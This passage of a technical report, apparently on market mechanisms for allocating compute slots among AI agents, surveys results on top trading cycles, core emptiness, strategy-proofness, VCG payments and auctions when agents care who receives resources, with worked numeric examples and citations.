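Even if an operator knows everyone's true preferences, so that lying isn't a problem, there may be no allocation in the core. This happens easily if agents insist on dealing directly with a partner. In one example from Klaus and Meo, three agents each want a direct swap. Agent 1 would most like to swap with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 1. Any swap leaves one agent out, and that agent can tempt one of the partners away.

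These preferences aren't additive, because each agent's view of who receives its slot depends on whose slot the agent gets in return. But Klaus and Meo show that additive preferences can also leave the core empty. In their three-agent example, J, K and M hold slots j, k and m. Each agent scores 0 for keeping its own slot.

- J values m at 3 and k at 1. It gains 2 if M gets slot j and 1 if K does.
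- K values j at 5 and m at 1. It gains 1 if M gets slot k and loses 2 if J does.
- M values j at 1 and k at −2. It gains 5 if K gets slot m and 1 if J does.

| Trade | Payoffs to J, K, M | Who would break away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | Any pair |
| J and K swap | 2, 3, 0 | J and M, who would get 5 and 2 |
| J and M swap | 5, 0, 2 | K and M, who would get 2 and 3 |
| K and M swap | 0, 2, 3 | J and K, who would get 2 and 3 |
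| J gets k, K gets m, M gets j | 3, −1, 6 | K alone |
| J gets m, K gets j, M gets k | 4, 6, −1 | M alone |

The three swaps form the same kind of circle as before. A three-way trade could break it, but both possible ones leave some agent worse off than not trading. If K lost only half a point when J took over its slot, the first three-way trade would give the agents 3, 0.5 and 6 points and would be in the core.

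Klaus and Meo prove that a three-agent market with additive preferences always has a nonempty strong core if every agent prefers both other slots to its own and would rather give its slot to either of the other agents than keep it. Under these conditions, no agent has a reason to refuse a trade outright.

The condition also simplifies their preferences. Each agent has four possible trades, since it can receive either of two slots and give its own to either of two agents. It always ranks the trade with the better slot and the better recipient first, and the one with the worse slot and the worse recipient last. Of the remaining two trades, an own-share-first agent prefers the one with the better slot, while a recipient-first agent prefers the one with the better recipient. Klaus and Meo could therefore prove the result by checking 64 cases.

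With four agents, the core can be empty even if everyone finds every slot and every recipient acceptable. In Klaus and Meo's example, three of the agents again prefer one another in a circle. A three-way trade among them would give one agent a payoff of 55, but that agent could get 60 by swapping with the fourth, which would accept any trade. The fourth agent gives it an alternative to the three-way trade, much as keeping their own slots did for K and M. For each of the 24 possible allocations, Klaus and Meo list a pair that would break away, and they extend the example to larger markets.

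Some of these markets have an empty core, but others don't. The A-B-C market with *p* = 4 and *q* = 3 has exactly one allocation in its strong core, the swap between A and C. Klaus and Meo proved that the strong core is never empty in three-agent markets that mix own-share-first and recipient-first agents. They could neither extend the result to four or more agents nor find a counterexample. Their proof for three agents goes through more than 27 cases and doesn't give a general method for finding an allocation in the strong core.

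Agents can also care about trades that involve neither their new slot nor their old one. *The core of a housing market with externalities* (Saglam and Mumcu, 2007) shows that the core can then be empty or contain several allocations. In the paper's three-agent example with an empty core, one agent prefers no trade to a swap between the other two. The three possible swaps again form a cycle, in which two agents would always abandon the current swap for the next.

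### Why truthful rules leave so little choice

A nonempty core doesn't guarantee that a truthful rule exists. In the market with F, G and H, the three-way trade and the swap are both in the strong core, but F and H disagree about which is better. Whichever the rule picks, either F or H has a reason to lie.

In *Strategy-proofness and Essentially Single-valued Cores*, Sönmez (1999) showed that if a rule is individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof, then every agent is indifferent among all allocations in the strong core, and the rule chooses one of them whenever the strong core is not empty. The theorem doesn't restrict the rule's choice when the strong core is empty, and strong displacement concerns often make it empty.

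Ehlers (2018), in *Strategy-proofness and essentially single-valued cores revisited*, proved a similar result for the γ-core, in which a group that breaks away expects everyone else to return to their endowments. If a rule has the three properties, then whenever the γ-core is not empty, the rule chooses from it and all agents are indifferent among its allocations. Ehlers also showed that this can fail for larger versions of the core.

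A much stronger conclusion follows if agents can have strict preferences about trades they take no part in. In *Expectations, cores, and strategy-proofness under externalities*, Fonseca-Mairena and Triossi assume that, for any allocation an agent likes at least as well as the original endowments, the agent can claim to prefer those endowments to everything it likes less than that allocation. They prove that a rule with the three properties then exists only if, in every market, all agents are indifferent among all allocations that are both efficient and individually rational.

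Few collections of markets could meet this condition. With *p* = 4 and *q* = 3, the A-B-C market has two allocations that are efficient and individually rational: the swap between A and C, which gives A, B and C utilities of 2, 0 and 2, and the swap between B and C, which gives them 0, 1 and 1. A prefers the first and B the second. Suppose A and B each slightly prefer a swap between the other two agents to no trade at all. Both allocations would then remain efficient and individually rational under strict preferences. If the agents could report any strict ranking of allocations, this market alone would rule out a truthful rule.

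This is consistent with the success of TTC with selfish agents. A selfish agent that keeps its own slot does not care what the others do, so it cannot make the claims that Fonseca-Mairena and Triossi assume.

Weakening individual rationality doesn't solve the problem either. A weaker version guarantees each agent an outcome at least as good as the worst it could face after keeping its endowment. In *Incentives and implementation in allocation problems with externalities*, Fonseca-Mairena and Triossi-Verondini prove that, in general, no mechanism can combine this guarantee with efficiency if each agent must have a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do.

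They do find mechanisms that lead to a version of the core in Nash equilibrium, where each agent's strategy is best given the strategies of the others. This version, the α-core, assumes that a group breaks away only if it would gain no matter how outsiders reacted. Such a mechanism could suit agents who know one another well. But it loses a major advantage of TTC, because agents would again have to predict how the others will behave.

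### Agents that welcome others' gains

In the examples above, one agent objects to a trade that others want, but concern for others can also make agreement easier. In *Housing Market Models with Consumption Externalities* (Graziano, Meo and Yannelis, 2018), agents rank whole allocations and may care about every slot that anyone receives. Without further restrictions, a market may have no stable allocation, which means that under every allocation some group would want to rearrange the slots its members received.

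The paper, published in revised form in 2020, shows that certain kinds of altruism remove this problem. Under the simplest condition, whenever a group can rearrange its members' slots in a way they all prefer, everyone outside the group prefers the result too. P in the earlier example violates this condition because it opposes a swap that Q and R both want.

Graziano and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough to guarantee that stable allocations exist. Suppose the members of one group prefer allocation *x* to allocation *y*, and a separate group then rearranges its own slots in *x* in a way that all its members prefer. The condition requires the first group to still prefer the resulting allocation to *y*. Under this condition, some group can also move directly from any unstable allocation to a stable one that all its members prefer.

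These preferences need not be own-share-first. In one example, an agent ignores its own slot and ranks allocations exactly as another agent does. AI agents working for the same user might behave this way if they all want the most urgent task to finish first. Agents working for competing users would be much less likely to satisfy either condition. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem establishes only that stable allocations exist, and agents might still have reasons to misreport their preferences.

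### The cost of finding an allocation

Even when agents report honestly, the operator has to find a good allocation. TTC does this quickly because it needs only one pointer from each agent in each round. Finding a good allocation can be much harder when agents rank combinations of slots and recipients.

According to *The Temporary Exchange Problem*, finding a Pareto efficient allocation is NP-hard if agents can be indifferent between some combinations, even if each agent finds at most four combinations acceptable. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If agents can be indifferent, deciding whether the core is empty is also NP-hard, even with at most six acceptable combinations per agent.

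Strict preferences make it easier to find a Pareto efficient allocation, because a polynomial-time algorithm can then do so, but that allocation may leave some agents worse off than they were with their endowments. Even with strict preferences, it is coNP-complete to decide whether a given allocation is weakly Pareto efficient, meaning that no other allocation would make every agent better off.

These results don't rule out computing good allocations for small clusters. Aziz and Lee formulate the search as an integer program with one yes-or-no variable for each combination of an agent, the slot it receives and the agent that gets its old slot. That comes to about 1,000 variables for ten agents and a million for a hundred. An operator could use existing optimization software to solve the program, though hard instances could still take a long time.

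Aziz and Lee also give a polynomial-time algorithm for agents that rank slots and recipients separately. It looks for allocations that cannot be improved unambiguously. An improvement is unambiguous if it gives at least one agent a better slot or a better recipient and gives no agent a worse slot or a worse recipient.

We can try the algorithm on the A-B-C market with *p* = 4 and *q* = 3. Each agent first lists the slots it likes at least as well as its own, and the agents to whom it would give its slot at least as willingly as keep it. An agent can receive a slot only if the slot is on its list and the agent is on the holder's list. This rules out giving a to B or b to A. The algorithm then removes the worst entries from one list at a time, as long as some allocation still satisfies all the lists.

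If the procedure first removes slot a from A's list, A must get c, so A and C swap. If it first removes slot b from B's list, B must get c, so B and C swap. The operator has to choose the order of removal, and that choice decides whether A or B benefits.

The algorithm is fast partly because it ignores how strong agents' preferences are. If A lost only half a point from having B in slot a, A would still gain 2.5 points from swapping with B. The algorithm would rule out this trade because, leaving aside the slot A receives in return, A would rather keep slot a than let B use it.

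### What the worst case leaves unmeasured

An impossibility theorem requires only one market in which an agent gains by lying, so an operator can't use Klaus's theorem to judge how common such markets are, how much an agent could gain, or whether the agent would know enough to choose the right lie.

In the A-B-C market, A's lie works because C's favourite slot is a. If C liked b best instead, ranking c first would create a three-way loop in which A gets c, a worse slot, and B still gets a, which A wanted to prevent. If A knows that B likes a best, and believes that C's favourite is a with probability *r* and b otherwise, ranking c first changes A's expected payoff by *rp* − 1. With *p* = 2, the lie raises A's expected payoff only if A thinks it more likely than not that C's favourite is a.

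Suppose A knows nothing about B's and C's rankings, and all 36 combinations are equally likely. B and C care only about their own slots and report honestly. With *p* = 2, A could gain by lying in only 4 of the 36 cases, by one point in each, but it cannot tell which cases those are. Honest reporting gives A an average of 1.06 points, while moving c to the top of its list gives 0.94. Honesty is A's best policy for every *p* up to 3, even though the gap test fails as soon as *p* reaches 1.

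When *p* is above 3, A can benefit from lying even if it knows nothing about the others. With *p* = 4, reporting its true ranking gives A an average of 0.28 points, while reporting c, a, b gives it 0.56 because A then never swaps with B.

These averages depend on every ranking being equally likely. In a real cluster, agents may all want the same fast processors, and an agent that trades there every day could learn what the others usually report. It could then work out when lying would benefit it, even with *p* well below 3.

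## Other rules: priority orders and payments

When displacement concerns are strong, no rule without payments can be truthful, efficient and protective of endowments in every market. An operator has two main alternatives to TTC, which are to stop protecting endowments and let agents choose slots in turn, or to introduce payments.

### Choosing in turn

In a *serial dictatorship*, agents choose one at a time in a fixed order, and each takes its favourite remaining slot. The order might reflect how urgent the agents' tasks are. In a *random serial dictatorship*, the operator draws the order at random. *Breaking Ties among Equals* (2024) also covers sequential dictatorships, in which the next agent to choose can depend on what earlier agents took.

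Agents that don't care what others receive have no reason to lie under a serial dictatorship, because an agent's list matters only when its turn comes, and by then the earlier choices are final. The outcome is also Pareto efficient, since an agent could get a better slot only by taking one from someone who chose earlier. *Incentive compatible allocation and exchange of discrete resources* (Pycia and Ünver, 2017) describes every group strategy-proof and Pareto efficient rule for such agents, including serial dictatorship and TTC. Unlike serial dictatorship, TTC takes into account who holds which slot at the start.

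Like TTC, a serial dictatorship is non-bossy, so agents with own-share-first preferences still do best by being honest. Here too, stronger concerns about others' shares can make honesty a worse choice. In the A-B-C market with *p* = 4 and *q* = 3, A loses 4 points if B gets slot a, and B loses 3 if A gets slot b. Suppose the agents know one another's values and choose in the order A, B, C. B will take a if it is available, so A gets −1 by taking b, its favourite, and −2 by taking c. A therefore does best by taking a, the slot it likes least, for a payoff of 0. If C chose second, C would take a, so A could safely take b and get 3. To choose well, A therefore needs to know who chooses next and what that agent wants.

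An operator could restore honesty by letting the first agent choose a whole allocation and later agents break any ties. This rule is truthful and Pareto efficient whatever the agents care about. But if A went first, it would choose the three-way trade that gives it 3 points and leaves B with −2, and B could not block it.

### What slot holders lose

Serial dictatorship ignores endowments. If A liked its own slot best and C chose first, C would take slot a and A would get something worse.

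The operator could let each holder either keep its slot or give it up and join the queue, but this can discourage trade. Suppose an agent values three slots at 3, 2 and 0 points and holds the one worth 2. If it expects an equal chance of getting each slot, joining the queue is worth about 1.67 points, so it keeps its slot, even if the holder of the best slot wants to swap.

Abdülkadiroğlu and Sönmez (*House allocation with existing tenants*, 1999) observed this problem in housing, where tenants often have to give up one house before they can get another. They proposed a rule that combines TTC with a priority order. Each occupied house points to its tenant, each vacant house points to the remaining agent with the highest priority, and agents in loops trade as usual. For selfish agents, this rule is individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof. It reduces to TTC if every agent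 holds a house and none is vacant, and to serial dictatorship if no agent holds a house.

A year earlier, the same two economists had proved that random serial dictatorship produces the same lottery over allocations as handing out the houses at random and then running TTC. So if no agent has a prior claim to a slot, an operator who wants to treat agents equally can use either method.

### Choosing next to friends

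Some displacement concerns come from wanting to be near particular others. *A Field Study on Matching with Network Externalities* (Baccara, Imrohoroglu and colleagues, 2012) measured how ties to colleagues, coauthors and friends affected professors' choices of offices in a new building. AI agents that exchange a lot of data might similarly want neighbouring machines.

*Keeping Your Friends Close* (Elkind, Tsang and colleagues, 2020) studies a village allocating plots of land. Each buyer values each plot at between 0 and 1, has at most one friend, and gains an extra *φ* from living next to that friend. Buyers don't care who else lives nearby.

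Ordinary serial dictatorship works badly in this village. In one example, four plots lie in a row and *φ* is 0.4. Buyers 1 and 4 are friends, as are buyers 2 and 3, and they choose in numerical order. Buyer 1 likes the first plot best but takes the second, because otherwise buyers 2 and 3 would take the two middle plots and leave buyer 4 at the far end. Buyer 4 then gets the first plot, next to buyer 1, but both would be better off if they swapped.

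One remedy is to let each buyer name a friend, who chooses next. This works if friendship is worth more than any plot. Otherwise, a buyer may gain by naming someone else. In another example, buyer 1 wants to live next to buyer 2, but buyer 2 would take a different plot if invited to choose next. Buyer 1 instead names buyer 3, who takes that plot, so buyer 2 has to take the one beside buyer 1. The lie raises buyer 1's payoff from 1 to 1.4.

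Elkind and colleagues solve this by requiring the named friend to take an adjacent plot if there is one. They prove that buyers then have no reason to lie about friendships and that the outcome is Pareto efficient, whatever friendship is worth. However, a friend may have to accept a plot worth 0 when plots worth 1 are still available, even if the friendship is worth only 0.1. They consider three ways of letting the friend decline, but under each one buyers can again gain by lying.

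The table gives bounds on the total payoff for villages where every plot is worth 0 or 1 to each buyer and all friendships have the same value. The first two rules also let buyers wait if every remaining plot is worth 0 to them. Percentages are shares of the best possible total.

| Value of friendship, *φ* | Guarantee if the friend must choose an adjacent plot | Guarantee if pairs of friends choose first | Ceiling for any truthful rule |
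|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 2% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 8% | 50% |
| 2 | 17% | 25% | 80% |
| 10 | 5% | 25% | 95% |

The guarantee in the second column falls when friendship becomes very valuable, because strangers may take the only adjacent plots before a pair of friends chooses. Letting friends go first avoids this but rewards buyers who invent friendships, so the third column assumes buyers report friendships honestly.

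The ceiling in the last column applies even if the operator knows who is friends with whom. Suppose one central plot borders all the others and no other two plots are adjacent. Every buyer has a friend and cares only about living next to that friend. Two friends can be neighbours only if one of them gets the central plot, so in a large village most pairs have little chance of being neighbours. Now suppose one buyer values the central plot itself at 1. A truthful rule can't give this buyer the plot much more often than before, because a buyer who only wanted to be near a friend would then make the same claim. The best total is 1 + 2*φ*, but a truthful rule can achieve only about 2*φ* on average.

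Weak friendships can therefore be worse than none. Without friendships, nobody has a reason to make the false claim, and a variant of random serial dictatorship achieves about 69% of the best total. Buyers who value all plots equally also fail the gap test if they care even slightly about a friend.

### How payments make honesty pay

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule uses payments to make truthful reporting each agent's best strategy. Each agent reports how much it values every whole allocation, including any displacement concerns. The rule chooses the allocation with the highest total value. Each agent then pays for the loss it causes the others, which is the highest total value they could have had minus the total value they get.

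We can apply this to the A-B-C market by treating all the slots as common property and the points as money. Each of the last three columns of the table leaves out a different agent's value.

| A, B, C receive | Values to A, B, C | Total | Without A | Without B | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c (TTC) | −1, −1, 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| b, c, a | 3, −2, 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| c, a, b | −2, 2, 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
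| c, b, a | 2, 0, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| a, c, b | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b, c (no trade) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule chooses the swap between A and C, which has a total value of 4. B and C together get 2 points from it but could have had 3, so A pays 1. A and C get 4 but could have had 5, so B also pays 1. A and B get 2 and could not have had more, so C pays nothing. After payments, A has 1 point, B has −1 and C has 2.

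Honesty is a dominant strategy: it is best whatever the others report. A's payoff is the total value of the chosen allocation, using A's true value and the others' reported values, minus a number that A's report can't change, which is 3 here. If A reports honestly, the rule maximizes the same total that A wants to maximize.

Suppose A reports that the three-way trade that gives it b is worth 5 instead of 3. The reported total for that trade rises to 5, so the rule chooses it. The trade is really worth 3 points to A, but A has to pay 3 because B and C now get a total of 0 instead of 3. A ends up with 0 instead of 1.

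This argument still holds when A dislikes B having slot a, because the values A reports already include that dislike. In *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005) make the same point about agents that care how all the goods are divided. They also describe a theorem by Roberts that limits which rules can make honesty a dominant strategy. If there are at least three possible allocations and agents can place any values on them, such a rule must maximize a weighted sum of the agents' values plus a fixed bonus for each allocation. An operator could use such a bonus to discourage reassignments, but in the A-B-C market a bonus above 4 for not trading would also block the swap between A and C.

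The argument requires agents to know their own values. If A's loss depends on what B secretly plans to run in slot a, A can't report that loss accurately. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that full efficiency is generally impossible when agents' values depend on each other's private information and that information has several dimensions.

### Who pays and who keeps the money

B keeps its own slot but still has to pay 1 point, because A and C would prefer the three-way trade, which B's objection prevents. VCG charges B because it treats slot b as common property, so an agent that owned slot b would have good reason not to take part.

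To protect endowments, the operator could base each agent's payment on the difference between what the others get and the most they could get if that agent kept its slot. A and B would then pay nothing, and C would receive 2 points, because A and B together get 2 from the chosen swap but could get only 0 if C kept slot c. Honesty would still be a dominant strategy, and no agent would end up worse off than with its endowment. Payments therefore get around Klaus's impossibility theorem, but the operator would have to supply the 2 points.

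Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite (2023), in *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities*, note that a VCG rule can't in general both protect participants and avoid a deficit. It can do both in the part of their model that resembles the A-B-C market. In that part, a government assigns radio frequencies to telecom firms that start with nothing, and a firm that receives no frequencies isn't harmed by what others receive.

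In the common-property version, the operator collects 2 points. It can't simply divide them equally among the agents, because A could then gain by misreporting. Suppose A says the three-way trade is worth 3.9 instead of 3. The rule still chooses the swap between A and C, and A still pays 1, but B's payment rises from 1 to 1.9. A's equal share of the total would therefore rise by 0.3 points.

Even without a rebate, A might tell this lie because it wants B to pay more. VCG is bossy, just like the second-price auction in Paes Leme and colleagues' example. It can account for an agent's concern about who gets a slot, but not about how much others pay. In *Approaching Utopia*, Fiat, Karlin and colleagues (2012) show that even infinitesimal spite can eliminate a winner's profit. For agents that would sacrifice only a very small amount to change what others pay, they propose a modified rule under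 which an agent loses more the further its lie is from the truth.

They also question whether a rule should count spite in social welfare. VCG treats the 4 points A loses when B has slot a like any other loss. An operator may not want to reassign slots to satisfy one agent's grudge against another.

Agents' budgets also affect the outcome. Suppose A's user is rich enough to pay three times as much for the same benefit. A's values for the three-way trade and the swap with C would rise from 3 and 2 to 9 and 6, so the three-way trade would win by 9 points to 8. B would end up with −2 and receive no compensation. An agent with too little money may be unable to make the payment that its true values require. If the operator lowers the payment to what the agent can afford, the agent no longer pays the full cost of its report and may gain by misreporting its values.

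### The work of reporting and computing values

Under VCG, each agent in a ten-agent market would have to value millions of allocations. The number grows even faster if agents can receive more than one item. *Ex-Post Equilibrium and VCG Mechanisms* (2012) gives (*N* + 1)^*G* possible allocations for *N* agents and *G* goods when some goods may remain unassigned.

Agents with additive preferences can report far fewer numbers. In a ten-agent market, an agent could report ten values for the slots and nine for the possible recipients of its old slot. Finding the allocation with the highest total value is then harder than reporting the values, and can become very difficult in large markets.

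A scheduler might use an approximate method instead, but *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) points out that VCG payments may not keep agents honest if the method can miss the true optimum. Each agent's payoff rises with the total value, so an agent that knew the method was about to miss a better allocation could gain by misreporting to steer the method to it.

### Auctions where losers care who wins

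An operator might prefer to auction the slots because bidders need to name only a price, but an agent with displacement concerns can't settle on a price until it knows who will win if it loses. In an example from Jehiel and Moldovanu, three firms value an item equally and bid for it in a second-price auction. Firms 1 and 2 each most fear losing to the other. In one equilibrium they bid against each other, and the winner pays a high price to keep the other out. In another, firm 3 wins at a much lower price. Both equilibria arise from the same values, so the operator can't predict which will occur.

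A firm can also gain by not taking part. Suppose two established firms have no use for an item themselves, but each would lose 15 if a new competitor got it. The competitor values it at 10. Either established firm would pay 10 to keep the competitor out, but each would rather let the other pay. In Jehiel and Moldovanu's version of this example, there is no equilibrium in which all three firms are certain to take part.

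A seller can exploit the same fears to collect money from agents that don't receive the item, and may do best by not selling it (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, 1996). In the example with the two established firms, the seller could threaten to give the item to the competitor if either firm refused to pay. Each firm would pay up to 15 to prevent this, so the seller could collect 30 and keep the item, although no bidder values it at more than 10. An operator who keeps the revenue from compute slots would have a similar incentive to threaten agents with giving slots to the recipients they dislike most.

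Agents can't always correct a bad allocation by reselling slots to one another. In a four-firm example from Jehiel and Moldovanu, the item always ends up with firm 2, whoever owned it first. Firm 2 values the item at 10.1, but its ownership costs the other firms a total of 4, for a net value of 6.1. The net value would have been 6.5 if firm 1 had owned it. Resale reaches the best outcome if every firm can veto every sale, including sales between other firms.

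### A learned pricing rule for compute

Markets in GPU time already operate, and requests there arrive continuously instead of all at once. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Dehghan, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for this setting. Each task requires one or more resources, and its value, duration and resource needs are private information. The provider must accept or reject each task on arrival, without knowing what will come later.

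A neural network learns which tasks to accept. Its structure ensures that reporting a higher value never lowers a task's chance of being accepted, and that reporting a longer duration or greater resource needs never raises it. An accepted task pays the *critical payment*, the lowest value at which the rule would have accepted it with the same duration and needs. The network has no simple formula for this threshold, so the rule searches for it numerically and charges a proven upper bound very close to it. The rule also uses this bound to decide whether to accept the task.

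Suppose the threshold is 5 and the owner values the task at 8. The owner pays 5 whether it reports 8 or 80, and loses the slot if it reports 4. Overstating the duration never lowers the price and may raise it. If the owner understates the duration, the task is left unfinished and the owner still has to pay. The owner therefore does best by reporting truthfully, however the network was trained.

In simulations with four types of resources, the rule achieved 97.8% of an upper bound on the total value that a provider could obtain by knowing all future tasks. An earlier truthful rule based on a linear formula achieved 93.8%, and first-come, first-served achieved 89.0%. But the owners paid more than 94% of the value of the completed tasks, so they kept less than 6% unless the provider returned some of the money.

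The proof assumes that owners care only about finishing their own tasks and about what they pay. It also assumes that each owner uses the system once and can't misreport when its task arrives. An owner with displacement concerns might overstate its task's duration to keep a rival out. If the task is worth 8 and the owner pays 6 for a longer duration instead of 5 for the true one, its profit falls from 3 to 2. But if the extra time blocks a rival's task that would have harmed the owner by 4 points, the owner is 3 points better off than if it had told the truth.

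## Where compute and tools differ from houses

The housing market model assumes that each agent holds one slot, needs only one and can rank all the slots without ties, and that everyone stays until the trades are complete. Computing clusters often break these assumptions. Some GPUs are interchangeable, some jobs need several resources at once, and agents may crash, withdraw or arrive with nothing to trade. Each of these differences weakens some of TTC's guarantees, and modified rules restore them only in part.

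### Identical slots

A data centre may have hundreds of GPUs of the same model, and most agents won't care which one they get. TTC needs strict rankings, so the operator could break ties by a fixed rule, such as preferring the machine with the lower number. Saban and Sethuraman (2013), in *House Allocation with Indifferences*, show how this can fail with only two agents. The first holds machine a and likes a and b equally. The second holds b and prefers a. If the rule ranks a above b for the first agent, it keeps a, and the second misses a trade that would have left the first no worse off.

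In their extension of TTC, each agent points to the holders of all its equal favourites. Loops can overlap, and an agent that already has a favourite may need to stay so that others can trade through it. A group leaves only when every member holds one of its favourites and no member likes a slot outside the group equally well. If no group can leave, a selection rule picks loops that don't overlap, the agents in them trade, and the process repeats.

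If the process ends, the result is Pareto efficient and in the ordinary core. But a badly chosen selection rule can leave two agents swapping the same slots forever, and only some selection rules are strategy-proof.

*Top Trading Cycles with Indifferences under Matroid Constraints* (Kawase, 2026) gives a rule that postpones choices between options an agent likes equally. Suppose cluster a has two places, held by agents 1 and 2, and cluster b has one vacant place. Agent 1 likes the clusters equally, while agent 2 prefers b. If the rule immediately moved agent 1 to b, agent 2 would be stuck in a. Kawase's rule instead records only that agent 1 will get a place in one of the two clusters. It then gives agent 2 the place in b, and agent 1 stays in a.

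This rule is individually rational and Pareto efficient, and it runs in polynomial time. No group can make all its members better off by lying, but one member may be able to lie to help another without becoming worse off itself. No Pareto efficient rule can prevent this if agents may be indifferent between any slots.

That loophole matters for agents with displacement concerns. Suppose A likes b and c equally, and B and C both want a. By claiming to prefer c, A can make sure its old slot goes to C. An agent that uses displacement concerns only to break ties would have a good reason to do this.

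### When everyone agrees which slots are identical

*Shapley-Scarf Markets with Objective Indifferences* (Sandholtz and Tai, 2026) shows that much of the problem disappears if all agents agree on which slots are identical. Agents then rank types of slot instead of individual slots, and TTC is again Pareto efficient and group strategy-proof if the operator breaks ties within each type by a fixed order.

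It also closes A's loophole. Suppose one ranking of types gave A slot b and another gave it the identical slot c. Say the fixed order puts b above c. If A's true ranking were the one that led to c, A could get b by submitting the other ranking, which Roth's theorem rules out. A therefore gets the same slot whenever it gets that type, and because TTC is non-bossy, A can't change what anyone else receives without changing the type of slot it gets.

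Displacement concerns can still make the outcome inefficient. Suppose B and C start with identical GPU hours, and TTC gives B's hour to A and C's hour to D. If B would rather D had B's old hour, and C would rather A had C's, then A and D could swap hours. This would make B and C better off without making A or D worse off. TTC can't identify this swap because the agents report only types.

The strong core can also be empty. Suppose A holds a simulator licence and wants a GPU hour, while B and C hold identical GPU hours and both want the licence. If A trades with B, C can offer A an equally good hour, which would benefit C and leave A no worse off. If A trades with C, B can make the same offer. Both swaps are in the ordinary core, because A gains nothing by switching partners, but neither is in the strong core. The operator's tie-breaking order alone decides whether B or C gets the licence.

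Sandholtz and Tai prove that these guarantees depend on restricting the rankings agents can submit. If the operator lets one agent distinguish between slots that another treats as identical, TTC will be inefficient under some tie-breaking order. They give the example of a San Francisco primary school that offers both ordinary places and places in a Cantonese immersion programme, where some families may care which they get and others don't. Similarly, two GPUs of the same model may be interchangeable for most agents but not for an agent whose data is stored next to one of them. If the operator lists the GPUs as one type, that agent can't ask for the nearer one, but listing them separately may let indifferent agents help their friends by misreporting their rankings.

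Even if everyone agrees on the types, rules other than TTC can have its main properties, as the five-agent rule described earlier shows. Klaus showed by computer search that, with two types, no such rule exists for fewer than five agents. Nor does one exist for five agents if four hold one type and one holds the other.

### Agents that hold several slots

*Axioms for Top Trading Cycles in Multi-Object Reallocation* (Coreno and Feng, 2026) studies a version of TTC for agents with several slots each. In every round, each agent points to its favourite remaining slot, and each slot points to its owner. An agent can trade repeatedly and ends up with as many slots as it started with. It submits only one ranking of individual slots, since ranking bundles would be impractical when even 20 slots can form 15,504 different bundles of five.

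Sönmez's 1999 work implies that once any agent owns more than one slot, no rule can be individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof. One of Coreno and Feng's examples shows how TTC fails. U holds slots u1 and u2, V holds v, and T holds t. To fit the example, we can have U value t at 10, u2 at 8, v at 7 and u1 at 1, with a bundle worth the sum of its slots. V ranks the slots t, u2, v, u1, and T ranks them u2, u1, v, t.

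If everyone is honest, U trades u2 for t. V then keeps v, since it likes v better than u1, and U is left with t and u1, worth 11. But if U puts t, its favourite slot, at the bottom of its list, it first keeps u2. U, V and T then trade in a loop: V gets t, T gets u1, and U gets v. U has given up u1, its least favourite slot, and ends up with u2 and v, worth 15.

Coreno and Feng call this a *drop strategy*: the agent moves one slot it doesn't own to the bottom of its list. They also consider *truncation strategies*, in which an agent keeps its order but moves every slot below some cutoff to the bottom, except those it owns. Whether these lies can pay depends on how agents compare bundles:

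| How the agent compares bundles | Can truncating the list pay? | Can dropping one slot pay? |
|---|---|---|
| By the best slot in which they differ (*lexicographic* preferences) | No | No |
| Replacing any slot with a higher-ranked one improves a bundle (*responsive* preferences) | No | Yes |

U's preferences are responsive but not lexicographic, because two good slots can outweigh its favourite. Even with lexicographic preferences, TTC isn't fully strategy-proof, since more complicated lies can still benefit an agent. With responsive preferences, TTC doesn't resist drop strategies either, and any rule based on rankings of individual slots that does must give up individual rationality or leave some mutually beneficial one-for-one trades undone. But an agent has to know something about the others' rankings to use a drop strategy well. Coreno and Feng show that no profitable lie gives the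 agent a better best case or a better worst case than honesty.

TTC can also miss good trades even when everyone is honest. Suppose two agents rank four slots in the same order. The first agent holds the best and worst slots, and the second holds the middle two. From best to worst, the first values the four slots at 10, 8, 7 and 1, and the second values them at 10, 4, 3 and 1. Swapping both slots for both slots would raise the first agent's total from 11 to 15 and the second's from 7 to 11. TTC makes no trade, because every one-for-one exchange would give one of them a lower-ranked slot.

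### Resources that agents need together

The drop and truncation results assume that slots are substitutes. But an agent may need a GPU, a block of memory and a tool together, and have no use for any of them alone.

Feng (2025), in *Efficiency in Multiple-Type Housing Markets*, considers agents that each start with one item of every type and need one of every type, and mentions cloud computing as a possible application. Here too, full efficiency conflicts with individual rationality and strategy-proofness. There are two natural ways to adapt TTC:

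- The operator can run a separate market for each type. This is individually rational and strategy-proof if an agent's ranking of GPUs doesn't depend on which memory or tool it gets.
- The operator can have agents trade their whole bundles. This is individually rational and group strategy-proof even if the items depend on one another, but an agent can't get a better GPU while keeping its own memory.

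Ten agents and three types make 1,000 bundles possible, but an agent that trades whole bundles needs to rank only the ten that exist at the start. Bundle trading is also non-bossy, so it remains protected against agents that use displacement concerns only to break ties.

A more flexible version lets each agent choose its next slot based on those it has already received. Coreno and Feng show that this version is Pareto efficient if, at every stage, the agent would rather add one particular slot than any combination of the others. Many complementary needs don't meet this condition. For example, an agent may prefer a search tool to a GPU alone or memory alone, but prefer the GPU and memory together to the search tool. No single slot is then better for it than every combination of the others.

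### One user with several agents

Multiple ownership may be hidden if one user runs several agents that each hold one slot. In the original market, suppose A and C work for the same user. A values b at 10 and c at 6, and C values a at 5 and c at 0. Honest reports give A slot b and leave C with c, for a total of 10. If the user tells A to rank c first, A and C swap, and the total rises to 11.

Group strategy-proofness doesn't prevent this, because A ends up with a worse slot and agrees only on the user's behalf. In effect, the user has given A an additive preference in which having C in its old slot is worth 5. The operator could treat the user as a single participant with two slots, but that user could then have the same reason to lie as U.

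### Shares of several slots

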